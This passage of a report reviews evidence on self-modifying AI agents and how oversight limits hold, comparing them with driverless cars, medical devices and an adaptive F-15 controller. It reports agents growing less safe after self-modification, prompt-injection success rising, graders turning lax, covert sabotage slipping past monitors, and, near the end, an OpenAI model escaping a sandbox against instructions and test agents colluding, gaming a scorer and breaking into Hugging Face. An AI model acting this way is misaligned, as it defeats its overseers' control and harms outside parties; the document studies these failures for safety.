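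The change varied widely across the ten task categories. On phishing websites the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, while on tasks involving reCAPTCHA, which asks visitors to prove they are human, it fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. These figures are rough because each category has only about 14 tasks. The overall rise is large whether the final rate is the published 55.3% or 53.3%, the plain average of the ten categories after training. The starting rate of 39.5% equals the plain average before training, so the published final rate either weights the categories differently or contains a small error.

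### Safety after changes to memory

One agent became less safe even though it could change only its memory. Shao and colleagues gave SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent, three rounds of practice on 50 programming problems. The agent wrote down strategies that had worked, while the weights of its language model, the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, stayed fixed. With these notes, the model's refusal rate on 160 requests for malicious software fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its rate of successfully producing harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

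In this comparison, the model without notes received a one-line prompt, while the model with notes received a long one about completing coding tasks. A long prompt of that kind might lower refusals regardless of what the notes contain.

According to Pu and colleagues, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) provides a better control because the content of the memory varied while the weights and tests stayed the same. Agents became more likely to take unsafe actions when their memory held experience of carrying out harmless tasks. Experience of refusing requests made them less likely to do so, but they also refused more legitimate requests.

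Self-modification can also make an agent easier to attack. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or message that the agent will read. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) compares personal assistants before and after self-evolution. For an assistant built on the model GPT-OSS-20B, the attack success rate rose from 31.6% to 72.5% in one setting and from 0.0% to 35.0% in another. In a third, it rose from 2.7% to 7.5%, but this is a difference of a few episodes and could easily be chance. The rates from before self-evolution exclude episodes in which the original assistant behaved anomalously.

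For the assistants that changed by adding to a library of written skills, the researchers switched off further changes during each test and compared a digital fingerprint of the library before and after. This safeguard, which other studies could copy, confirmed that they had tested the intended version.

Agents can also draw the wrong lesson from success. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with six past interactions in the agent's memory. These memories steered the agent towards an action that had earned good ratings before but did not suit the new request. In one medical case, the agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Seven leading models acted unsafely 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the memories. Since the researchers wrote the memories by hand, the result shows that a misleading memory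 can do harm, but not how often ordinary work would produce one.

A longer simulation addressed that point in customer service. One copy of a language model played the customer and another played the agent, which stored the ratings it received. Shao and colleagues tested the agent with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so a study that stopped at round 50 would have missed the change. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it offered refunds freely.

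### Safety after changes to tools and workflow

To test agents that write their own tools, Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, for instance one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second was similar but carried a risk, such as an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. The agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In some cases the tool was faulty, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

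This result measures the level of safety but can't show a decline, because the experiment didn't test agents on the second task without an old tool available. The agents might have written equally unsafe code from scratch.

In one of the hand-made cases, an agent left its operating domain by reusing a tool. The agent wrote the tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. It later applied the tool to medical records, where the tool left ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The tool had not changed and worked as intended. Limiting its approval to customer data would have prevented the second use only if something checked the domain each time the agent called the tool.

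Agents were also poor at judging other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects to make 371 samples, then asked six models to turn each sample into a tool. The most cautious model refused 7.28% of the samples.

To test workflow changes, the researchers used AFlow, a program that searches for a better arrangement of steps. It started with a single step in which a model answers a programming question, and ran for 20 iterations scored only on coding tasks, while the model's weights stayed fixed. The chosen workflow has the model generate three answers and then selects one. Refusals of requests for malicious software fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

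The selecting step favours complete and detailed answers, and the most complete answer to a request to write malware is the most harmful, even though nothing in the workflow looks dangerous. A rough estimate of this effect assumes that each of the three responses is a refusal 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and that the selector always prefers an answer to a refusal. The workflow would then refuse only when all three responses were refusals, about 4.8% of the time. The close match with 5.6% may be partly luck, because refusals of the same request are unlikely to be independent.

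### Measures that change with the agent

In all these experiments, the safety test stayed the same while the agent changed. An agent that also revises its own measure of quality can lose that reference point. In *Who Grades the Grader?* (2026), by another group whose first author is also called Zhang, an agent's skills and the metric for judging them developed together. Pu and colleagues report that when the researchers removed the fixed reference examples, a metric for written reports came to pass almost every report, while the score for the agent's skills went up. Moser and colleagues had shown in theory that a proxy can rise without the quality it stands for, and this result is an experimental example. Pu and colleagues also cite Sahoo and colleagues (2026) as evidence that alignment-related behaviour can shift over a limited sequence of updates.

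A measure can also improve as it changes. *SkillCoach* (2026) lets a system revise its rubric, the list of criteria it uses to judge how an agent uses its skills. On 50 test cases from kinds of task the system had not seen, the revised rubric covered 83.70% of the key points in a reference prepared by people, up from 71.56% for the first rubric. It also did better on three other metrics. The two studies agree that a fixed outside reference matters, because it kept one measure accurate and the other became lax when it was removed.

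*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) includes such a reference. Its evaluators stay fixed between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, a new evaluator can replace the current one only after the system compares both on a fixed set of examples with objective or human labels. The system then rescores earlier agents as needed so all scores come from the same evaluator. It can also reward a new evaluator for rejecting bad outputs that its predecessor accepted. An operator could apply the same replacement rule to a gate, provided the agent cannot edit the labelled examples.

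### Tests of remedies

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of change. They gave the self-trained model extra safety training and told the agent with notes to treat its memories as references, not rules. They added a safety instruction to the selection step of the evolved workflow, and they told the agents that package outside projects to refuse unsafe ones.

| What changed | Safety measure | Original | After self-modification | With the remedy |
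|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7B base model) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals of malware requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (40 written cases) | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals of malware requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Outside tools (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals of malicious projects | Not applicable | 7.28% | 69.0% |

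Every remedy helped, but none restored the original level of safety. The agent with notes, for example, regained 12.5 of the 45 points it had lost. The largest gain was for outside tools, but every project in that test contained malicious code, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore does not measure how many harmless projects the instruction would make an agent reject. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each tool before the agent stores it and checking it again when the agent reuses it, but they did not test this.

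A narrow change scope is another possible remedy, but the memory experiment gives reason to doubt it. SE-Agent changed only its notes, one of the shallowest targets, and its refusals still fell by 45 points. To protect a behaviour, a scope has to exclude everything that can affect it, including the notes if the agent reads them before every task.

There is more evidence that rollback improves performance than that it improves safety. The Darwin Gödel Machine performed better when it could return to older versions in its archive. For safety, Shao and colleagues recommend permanent records of all changes and a tested way to restore an earlier version, but they did not measure the effect.

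Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents by Roesner and Kohno (2026) that shows why removing the source of a problem may not be enough. The researchers planted misleading tasks in the benchmark, and in response the meta-agent added a standing instruction to skip a check that confirms a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks. Further evolution on a clean benchmark did not remove the instruction, because nothing in that benchmark penalised the flaw, but evolution on a benchmark that penalised it did.

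Checking every update is the remedy closest to the gates in the formal proposals. ReSI (2026), another system in Pu and colleagues' survey, considers only candidates that still help with harmless requests and follow instructions well enough, and accepts the one with the largest safety gain. It sets the thresholds relative to the initial model, which should keep small losses from adding up over a long series of updates. If a gate compared each version with the one before and tolerated a loss of one percentage point, 49 accepted changes could lose 49 points. ReSI's four test models went through only one to three accepted rounds, too few to show whether the rule works over many updates.

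Pu and colleagues also report error rates for TeSearch (2026), which searches for a small set of tests that expose changes in an agent's behaviour. Its tests rejected 59.9% of the revisions that changed how a coding agent behaved, while the project's ordinary tests rejected 25.3%. TeSearch's tests also wrongly rejected 4.0% of the revisions that left the agent's behaviour unchanged. A change in behaviour need not be harmful, so these results do not measure how often harmful revisions are accepted, but they suggest that a project's existing tests make a weak gate.

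These checks mostly assume that the agent is not trying to get past them. *RSI Control* (2026) drops this assumption by having models attempt covert sabotage while they train a successor. Some of the attacks did not reduce the successor's performance on its assigned task. Pu and colleagues report that monitors with access to the saboteur's reasoning caught more attacks, but not all of them.

### Autonomy levels and operating domains

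None of these experiments measured how changing an agent's autonomy level or widening its operating domain affected harm. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents come closest, with comparisons in which the agent that writes the changes stays fixed. Those comparisons vary revision authority but measure task scores.

There is little evidence about operating domains, even on how well agents perform in them. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) reviews agents that work with images or physical movement as well as text. Jiang finds that researchers design and evaluate each self-improvement method within a single scenario, such as web navigation or robot manipulation. Whether a method works in another scenario is largely untested, and Jiang's predictions about which methods would are inferred from single-scenario results.

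Researchers could test staged autonomy directly with existing technology. They could give copies of one agent the same tasks and number of updates, and let one copy change only a setting, another its notes, a third its code and a fourth its gate. After each update, they would run the same safety tests on every copy, first inside the approved domain and then just outside it. Shao and colleagues' results do not allow this comparison, because each kind of change involved a different agent, model and test. The fall of 45 points for memory and 31 for workflow therefore does not show that changing memory is more dangerous.

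### Length of runs, models and measures

The experiments are short compared with the life of a deployed system. The notes came from three rounds and the workflow from 20 iterations. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 iterations, but these form a branching tree, so fewer than 80 changes separate the best agent from the original. The sudden decline at round 60 in the customer-service simulation is a reason not to assume that a flat result from a short run will continue.

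Before-and-after comparisons also do not separate some of the causes of a change in performance. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) proposes saving an agent in six successive states and testing each on separate tasks. A second agent works through the same tasks without updating itself, and the researchers subtract any change in its score from the first agent's. They also repeat the runs so that they don't mistake random variation for progress or decline. Shao and colleagues repeated some measurements, but their studies of weights and workflow compare a starting version with a single evolved one.

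The studies of weights mostly used small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which had poor refusal rates to begin with. The memory experiment doesn't have this limitation, because its 480-billion-parameter model initially refused nearly everything. Capability also doesn't clearly predict how badly memory will mislead an agent. In the 40 written cases, GPT-5 had the lowest unsafe rate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, another leading model at the time, had the highest. Developers have since released much stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the 2025 results don't show whether their safety would decline more or less.

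Most of the safety figures are refusal rates, which measure harm only indirectly. When SE-Agent's refusal rate fell to 54.4%, its rate of successful attacks was 20.6%, so the remaining quarter of its responses neither refused the request nor successfully carried it out. A language model judged the responses, and a different judge might have classified some of them differently. The test also consists of open requests for malware, which a cache agent would rarely receive. The agent that learned to give refunds too freely might do well on such a test, so an operator would need to measure the harms possible in the agent's own domain, such as wrong prices or unjustified refunds.

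## What cars, medical devices and flight control have shown

None of the experiments on self-modifying agents varied an autonomy level or an operating domain, but regulators of driverless cars vary both. Medical-device regulators approve some software changes before anyone has made them, and NASA has flown an aircraft with a controller that kept learning in flight. These industries have years of records from real use, although people still write most of the software changes.

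### How a driverless taxi service widened its domain

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, began carrying selected riders in the eastern suburbs of Phoenix in 2017 and opened rides without a driver to the public there in 2020, according to Waymo's *Taking our next step in city by bay* (2022). When the service enters a new area, the first riders are employees, in cars with a specialist behind the wheel, and members of the public ride later.

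Waymo took longer to extend driverless trips to freeways. In *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024), it announced driverless freeway trips in Phoenix for employees only. It had already driven millions of freeway miles in cars and trucks with a specialist on board. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. By then, according to *Taking riders further safely with freeways* (2025), it had driven millions of freeway miles with employees and guests in three cities and done further testing.

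California also licenses driverless cars in stages. A company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy its cars. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles. A company that later wants to change its operating parameters files an amendment with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, reviews passenger safety. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated safety plan that Waymo had submitted because it was adding territory and a new vehicle. A wider domain therefore brings a new review even when the cars stay at Level 4.

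Waymo, rather than the cars themselves, develops each software release, and it evaluates every candidate against its own acceptance criteria before putting it on the road.

### What the crash figures cover

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. The main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial contacts involving automated cars, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read 736 crash reports from several companies and judged in each case whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

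Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, or 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside.

The judgements about police reports are subjective, and Waymo served only parts of the urban areas. Teoh and colleagues also point out that beating the human average does not make a car safe, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

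Other methods give similar results. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, compared Waymo's crashes with human crash records adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Both analyses come from the company, though other researchers can check them against public data.

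Fatal crashes are too rare for samples of this size to show whether Waymo has fewer of them than human drivers. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data had about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles, or about one per 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

The same problem arises with ordinary crashes when cars enter a new area. In Austin, Waymo's cars had two crashes in their first 555,000 miles, or 3.6 per million, slightly above the human rate of 3.48. With only two crashes, the true rate could be from about 0.4 to 13 per million. The long record from Phoenix may suggest that the cars will do well in Austin, but there was not yet enough data from Austin to confirm it.

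California's minimum of 50,000 miles provides even less evidence. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only a crash rate above 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate. Ruling out a rate above the human one would take about 740,000 miles without a crash. The minimum ensures that a company has some experience at each stage, but not that its cars are as safe as human drivers.

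All of these comparisons combine many software releases. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for a reliable comparison, and it relies on its evaluation before release to decide whether a particular version is safe. Like the result from the cache agent's 3,000 tasks, the total is an average over versions, so a single bad release could go unnoticed. Still, Teoh and colleagues note that studies since 2017 have found reductions of 55% to 68%, which suggests that the company has kept its crash rate low while changing its software and widening its domain.

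### Fixes that did not hold

The crash comparisons leave out freeways. Teoh and colleagues excluded them, and Waymo still considers its freeway mileage too small to analyse. When the public started riding on freeways, the strongest published evidence of safety came from other roads.

Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after several of its cars had driven into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, attributes the incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or failed to recognise the zone. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

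Between 1 October and 6 November, eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo narrowed the cars' operating scope on 6 November to keep them away from closures, but three more drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November, according to a later recall filing reported in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Two days later, the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

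A construction closure can appear overnight and may not be on any map, so the car has to recognise from cones and signs that it has reached the edge of its domain. This ability had failed. Flooded roads caused similar trouble. According to NHTSA records, Waymo had tightened its weather limits by 20 April 2026 as an interim remedy. In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

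The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a crash rate would not have revealed them. The DMV acted because Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly entered places where people were working. It removed only freeways, where the problem had occurred, from the company's operating domain. Waymo could continue on surface streets, and the freeway ban stays in force until the company shows that its corrections work, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports.

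The US regulator is still investigating another fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were flashing. Waymo finished updating its fleet in November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the regulator opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. If a company's engineers cannot assume that their fix has removed a known fault, an operator should not assume that an agent's fix has done so.

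### The Cruise case

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Level 4 vehicles usually pull over as their fallback, which is the right response after most collisions. In this crash, the software mistook the collision for a side impact, did not detect that someone was under the car, and pulled over. Verifying a fallback is therefore not enough if the system can choose it in the wrong situation.

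Cruise also failed to report the crash fully to the federal regulator. California withdrew Cruise's permits for driverless deployment and testing, according to a California State Assembly document. The state had treated Waymo's freeway problem as a fault in one part of the domain, but it barred Cruise from operating without a driver anywhere in California. A regulator that relies on a company's own account of an incident has good reason to respond more strictly when that account is incomplete, and the same applies to anyone overseeing an agent that can edit its own logs.

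Waymo and Cruise had the same autonomy level in the same city, but good results from one were little evidence of how well the other performed. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a comparable crash rate for Cruise because only Waymo published the mileage they needed.

### People who watch reliable machines

Many schemes for AI agents rely on a person to monitor the system at the lower levels of autonomy. People monitor poorly when the automation is usually right. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and the operator looked up about a second before the impact. The board also criticised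 Uber for doing too little to counter its operators' complacency.

The psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this effect in a laboratory in 1993. Volunteers carried out two simulated flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault it missed. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. With no other tasks to do, people caught nearly all of them.

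An engineer who approves an agent's code changes between other jobs is in much the same position as the volunteers who did worst. If harmful proposals fall from 1% to 0.1% as the agent improves, but the engineer's catch rate falls from 82% to 33% over the same period, then harmful changes that get through fall from 0.18% to 0.067% of proposals. That is a reduction by a factor of less than three, compared with the factor of ten if the catch rate had held steady.

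Promotion rules that count failure-free weeks should allow for the fact that each such week improves the agent's record but probably also makes its supervisor less attentive. A test of the supervisor in the first month is therefore weak evidence of how attentive they will be in the sixth. The operator could keep measuring the supervisor's attention with the planted errors that Hsu and colleagues suggest, as long as those errors look like ordinary proposals.

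### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States normally have to return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. For software that uses machine learning, this could mean a new application after each important round of retraining. A predetermined change control plan lets the regulator review some changes as part of the original application. Guidance from the FDA (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

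- The description of modifications sets out each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, and what result counts as a pass.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination, and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

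A manufacturer can make the changes listed in an FDA-authorised plan without another submission, but only if it follows the plan exactly, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use, and the manufacturer should state whether it will make them automatically or by hand, according to Healthcare Dive. The FDA recommends only a "limited number" of modifications, each specific enough to test, according to FDA Law Blog's *Small change* (2025).

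In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that guides the person holding an ultrasound probe towards a usable image of the heart. The manufacturer had an early example of an approved plan for later modifications. Under the current rules, such a plan could cover a retrained version that gives better directions, if the plan described the retraining and the new version passed the agreed tests. A version that diagnosed heart disease from the image would have a different intended use and need a new application.

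The description corresponds to a self-modifying workflow's change scope, and the protocol corresponds to its gate. The cache company could write such a plan for its eviction threshold. The description would allow any value from one to sixty minutes. The protocol would require each new value to achieve a hit rate above 70% in a replay of recent traffic. The impact assessment would cover whether a series of small adjustments could leave old pages in the cache for too long. The agent could then change the threshold at night without waking anyone for approval.

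The same approach would not work for open-ended rewriting, because a plan has to list its changes in advance, and an agent is most useful as a programmer when it finds changes that nobody listed. The company could describe the changes loosely, as "improvements to the eviction routine", but then the protocol would have to work for almost any program, and no automatic gate can give the correct result for all of them.

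The FDA's guidance covers what a manufacturer should submit and contains no data on what happens to patients after updates. An approved plan shows that reviewers found the proposed tests convincing, but evidence that the updated devices are safe has to come from their use.

### The EU rule on substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction for the systems it classes as high-risk. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

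The FDA reviews the plan for changes before authorising a device. Under the Act, providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so nobody outside the company may have checked the planned changes.

The Act also does not treat an unplanned change as substantial if it affects neither compliance nor purpose. With a self-modifying system, someone would have to decide whether this is so after every unplanned rewrite. If the provider left that judgement to an automatic gate, a faulty change that the gate wrongly accepted would also avoid the new assessment that might have found the fault.

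### A learning controller on an F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System is the closest of these cases to a machine that modifies itself. It used a neural network on a modified F-15 to compare the aircraft's measured response with the intended one and adjust the flight controls in real time. The system was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable even if the damage was not known in advance.

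In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe a test in which the software froze one stabilator, a movable tail surface, as if it had jammed. Pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, both with the adaptive network on and with it off. Adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose, but in roll it produced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's late corrections make the swings larger.

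The network did better in a test that made the aircraft less stable, where it increased the stability margins. But it did not settle, and kept changing the controller as the aircraft continued to manoeuvre. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes a follow-on project that redesigned the adaptive part to reduce the oscillations. After simulated failures of a control surface, the new version performed better than both the first network and the controller without adaptation. Learning in flight could therefore help, but only after people had studied the first design's failures and replaced it.

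NASA limited the risk by testing the software on the ground first and then flying it only within a restricted range of flight conditions, as a NASA fact sheet describes. According to Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, the aircraft also kept its conventional control software alongside the research mode. The crew could switch back to the conventional controls, much as in the Simplex architecture.

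Certifying such a controller for ordinary service is much harder. Engineers usually calculate how much delay or extra sensitivity a controller can tolerate before the aircraft starts to oscillate, and repeat the calculation across the range of speeds and altitudes. The result applies to one set of control gains, the numbers that fix how strongly the controller reacts to an error. If a network changes the gains in flight, nobody has done the calculation for the resulting controller. Engineers would have to prove that the controller tolerates enough delay and extra sensitivity with every set of gains the network could reach, or restrict the network to a range they had already checked. The pilot adapts too, and the oscillation in roll shows that the pilot and an adapting controller can interfere with each other.

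The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) avoided this problem by limiting its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that developers freeze before approval, which excludes systems that keep learning in operation. A manufacturer can still retrain a model on the ground and submit the new version for approval, much as Waymo's engineers retrain and test before release.

### What carries over to software agents

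A software operator can copy the DMV's partial ban by withdrawing one permission and leaving the others in place. The operator can also use a change control plan for settings. Other features of these industries are harder to reproduce.

The F-15 obeyed the same laws of motion on every flight, and NASA chose the failure, speed and altitude to test. The network could change only numbers in a fixed program, which corresponds to Tan's self-tuning grade, yet the first design still gave mixed results. A software agent, by contrast, works among other programs that their owners may replace overnight. If the agent is also allowed to rewrite its own code, a small set of gains cannot describe all the programs it could become.

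Outside investigations are also slow compared with how quickly an agent can change itself. The school-bus inquiry opened about a year after Waymo updated its cars. An agent that changed itself twice a day would make about 730 changes in that time, and investigators might no longer be able to run the faulty version. The operator would have to keep every version, along with the data and tools it used, to make such an inquiry possible.

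Car crashes are also easier to count than most software failures, because companies must report them and miles driven provide a common measure of exposure. Even so, Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and read the descriptions by hand, a method they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. A software error such as an outdated price leaves no physical damage, and the company may learn of it only if a customer complains. Miles driven also have no obvious equivalent for an agent that both edits code and answers customers.

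Finally, people were responsible for nearly all the changes in these cases. When a fix fails, a regulator can question the engineers who chose it and stop the next release until it gets an answer. The F-15's network changed itself, but only during test flights, with a pilot on board and conventional controls available. None of the permits and approvals described here allows a system to rewrite its own code while in service.

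## What AI developers have reported about limits on their own agents

AI developers already use agents to help build the next generation of agents. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing about 80% of the company's code, and human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People at these companies still decide what to train and release, so the process is only partly self-modifying. Most public information about how well the limits on this process hold comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish.

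### How much of the research agents do

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a scale of how much of the company's AI research and development work Claude does. At level AL4, Claude leads the work and people supervise it. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made these ratings. They might overstate Claude's role in projects that a researcher steered, and people would have to re-rate a sample to check. A consistent bias would distort both figures in the same direction, so most of the rise would still be real. But if the rating model changed between February and August, that change could explain part of the rise.

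OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. OpenAI also counted 3.1 workdays of agent activity for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

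Both companies are measuring how much autonomy their agents have in practice, which is different from deciding how much they may have. Tan's ladder and the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose both require someone to examine the evidence for a level before the agent operates at it. Anthropic's 26% could become 50% without any such decision, because researchers hand over a little more each month.

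A drop in OpenAI's intervention rate would also be hard to interpret. The agents might need less help, or researchers who run four agents at once might have stopped looking closely, like the volunteers who missed most of the faults in a reliable engine monitor. To know which, OpenAI would need to measure how often the researchers miss a mistake.

### A model that OpenAI withdrew and restored

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that it took a model out of internal use and later brought it back. The company says it had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods, and that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered.

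In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one kept trying and got its results out after an hour. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. The boundary was clear in this case, but enforcement failed.

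OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would approve. Before restoring access, it built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole session and can pause it. The user then decides whether the model may continue.

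OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

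The replay also covered only situations that OpenAI already knew about. In July, the company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring limited access. It did not publish the number of sessions, so outsiders cannot use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the circumvention rate. Because OpenAI changed the model, the tests and the monitoring together, the result does not show which change helped most.

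### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had not applied comparable monitoring to some of its own security tests. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests, ExploitGym, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on the boundary around the test for protection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to work in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no contact with other agents.

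The specification of that boundary had a gap because the sandboxes shared a service for installing software that had internet access and let agents notice one another's activity. Enforcement then failed because the service had security flaws unknown to its developer.

Detection also failed. OpenAI had systems that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It later estimated that the monitoring it was running in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Because OpenAI had studied the incident by then, this estimate may overstate how well the monitoring available in July would have worked.

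In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI risks, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and looked for a way to cheat instead. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

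The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable, because the records were so long. OpenAI's own response was outside their remit, so the timeline of what the company knew rests on its own account, including OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
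| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents' activity, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the shared service offline and begins repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
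| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

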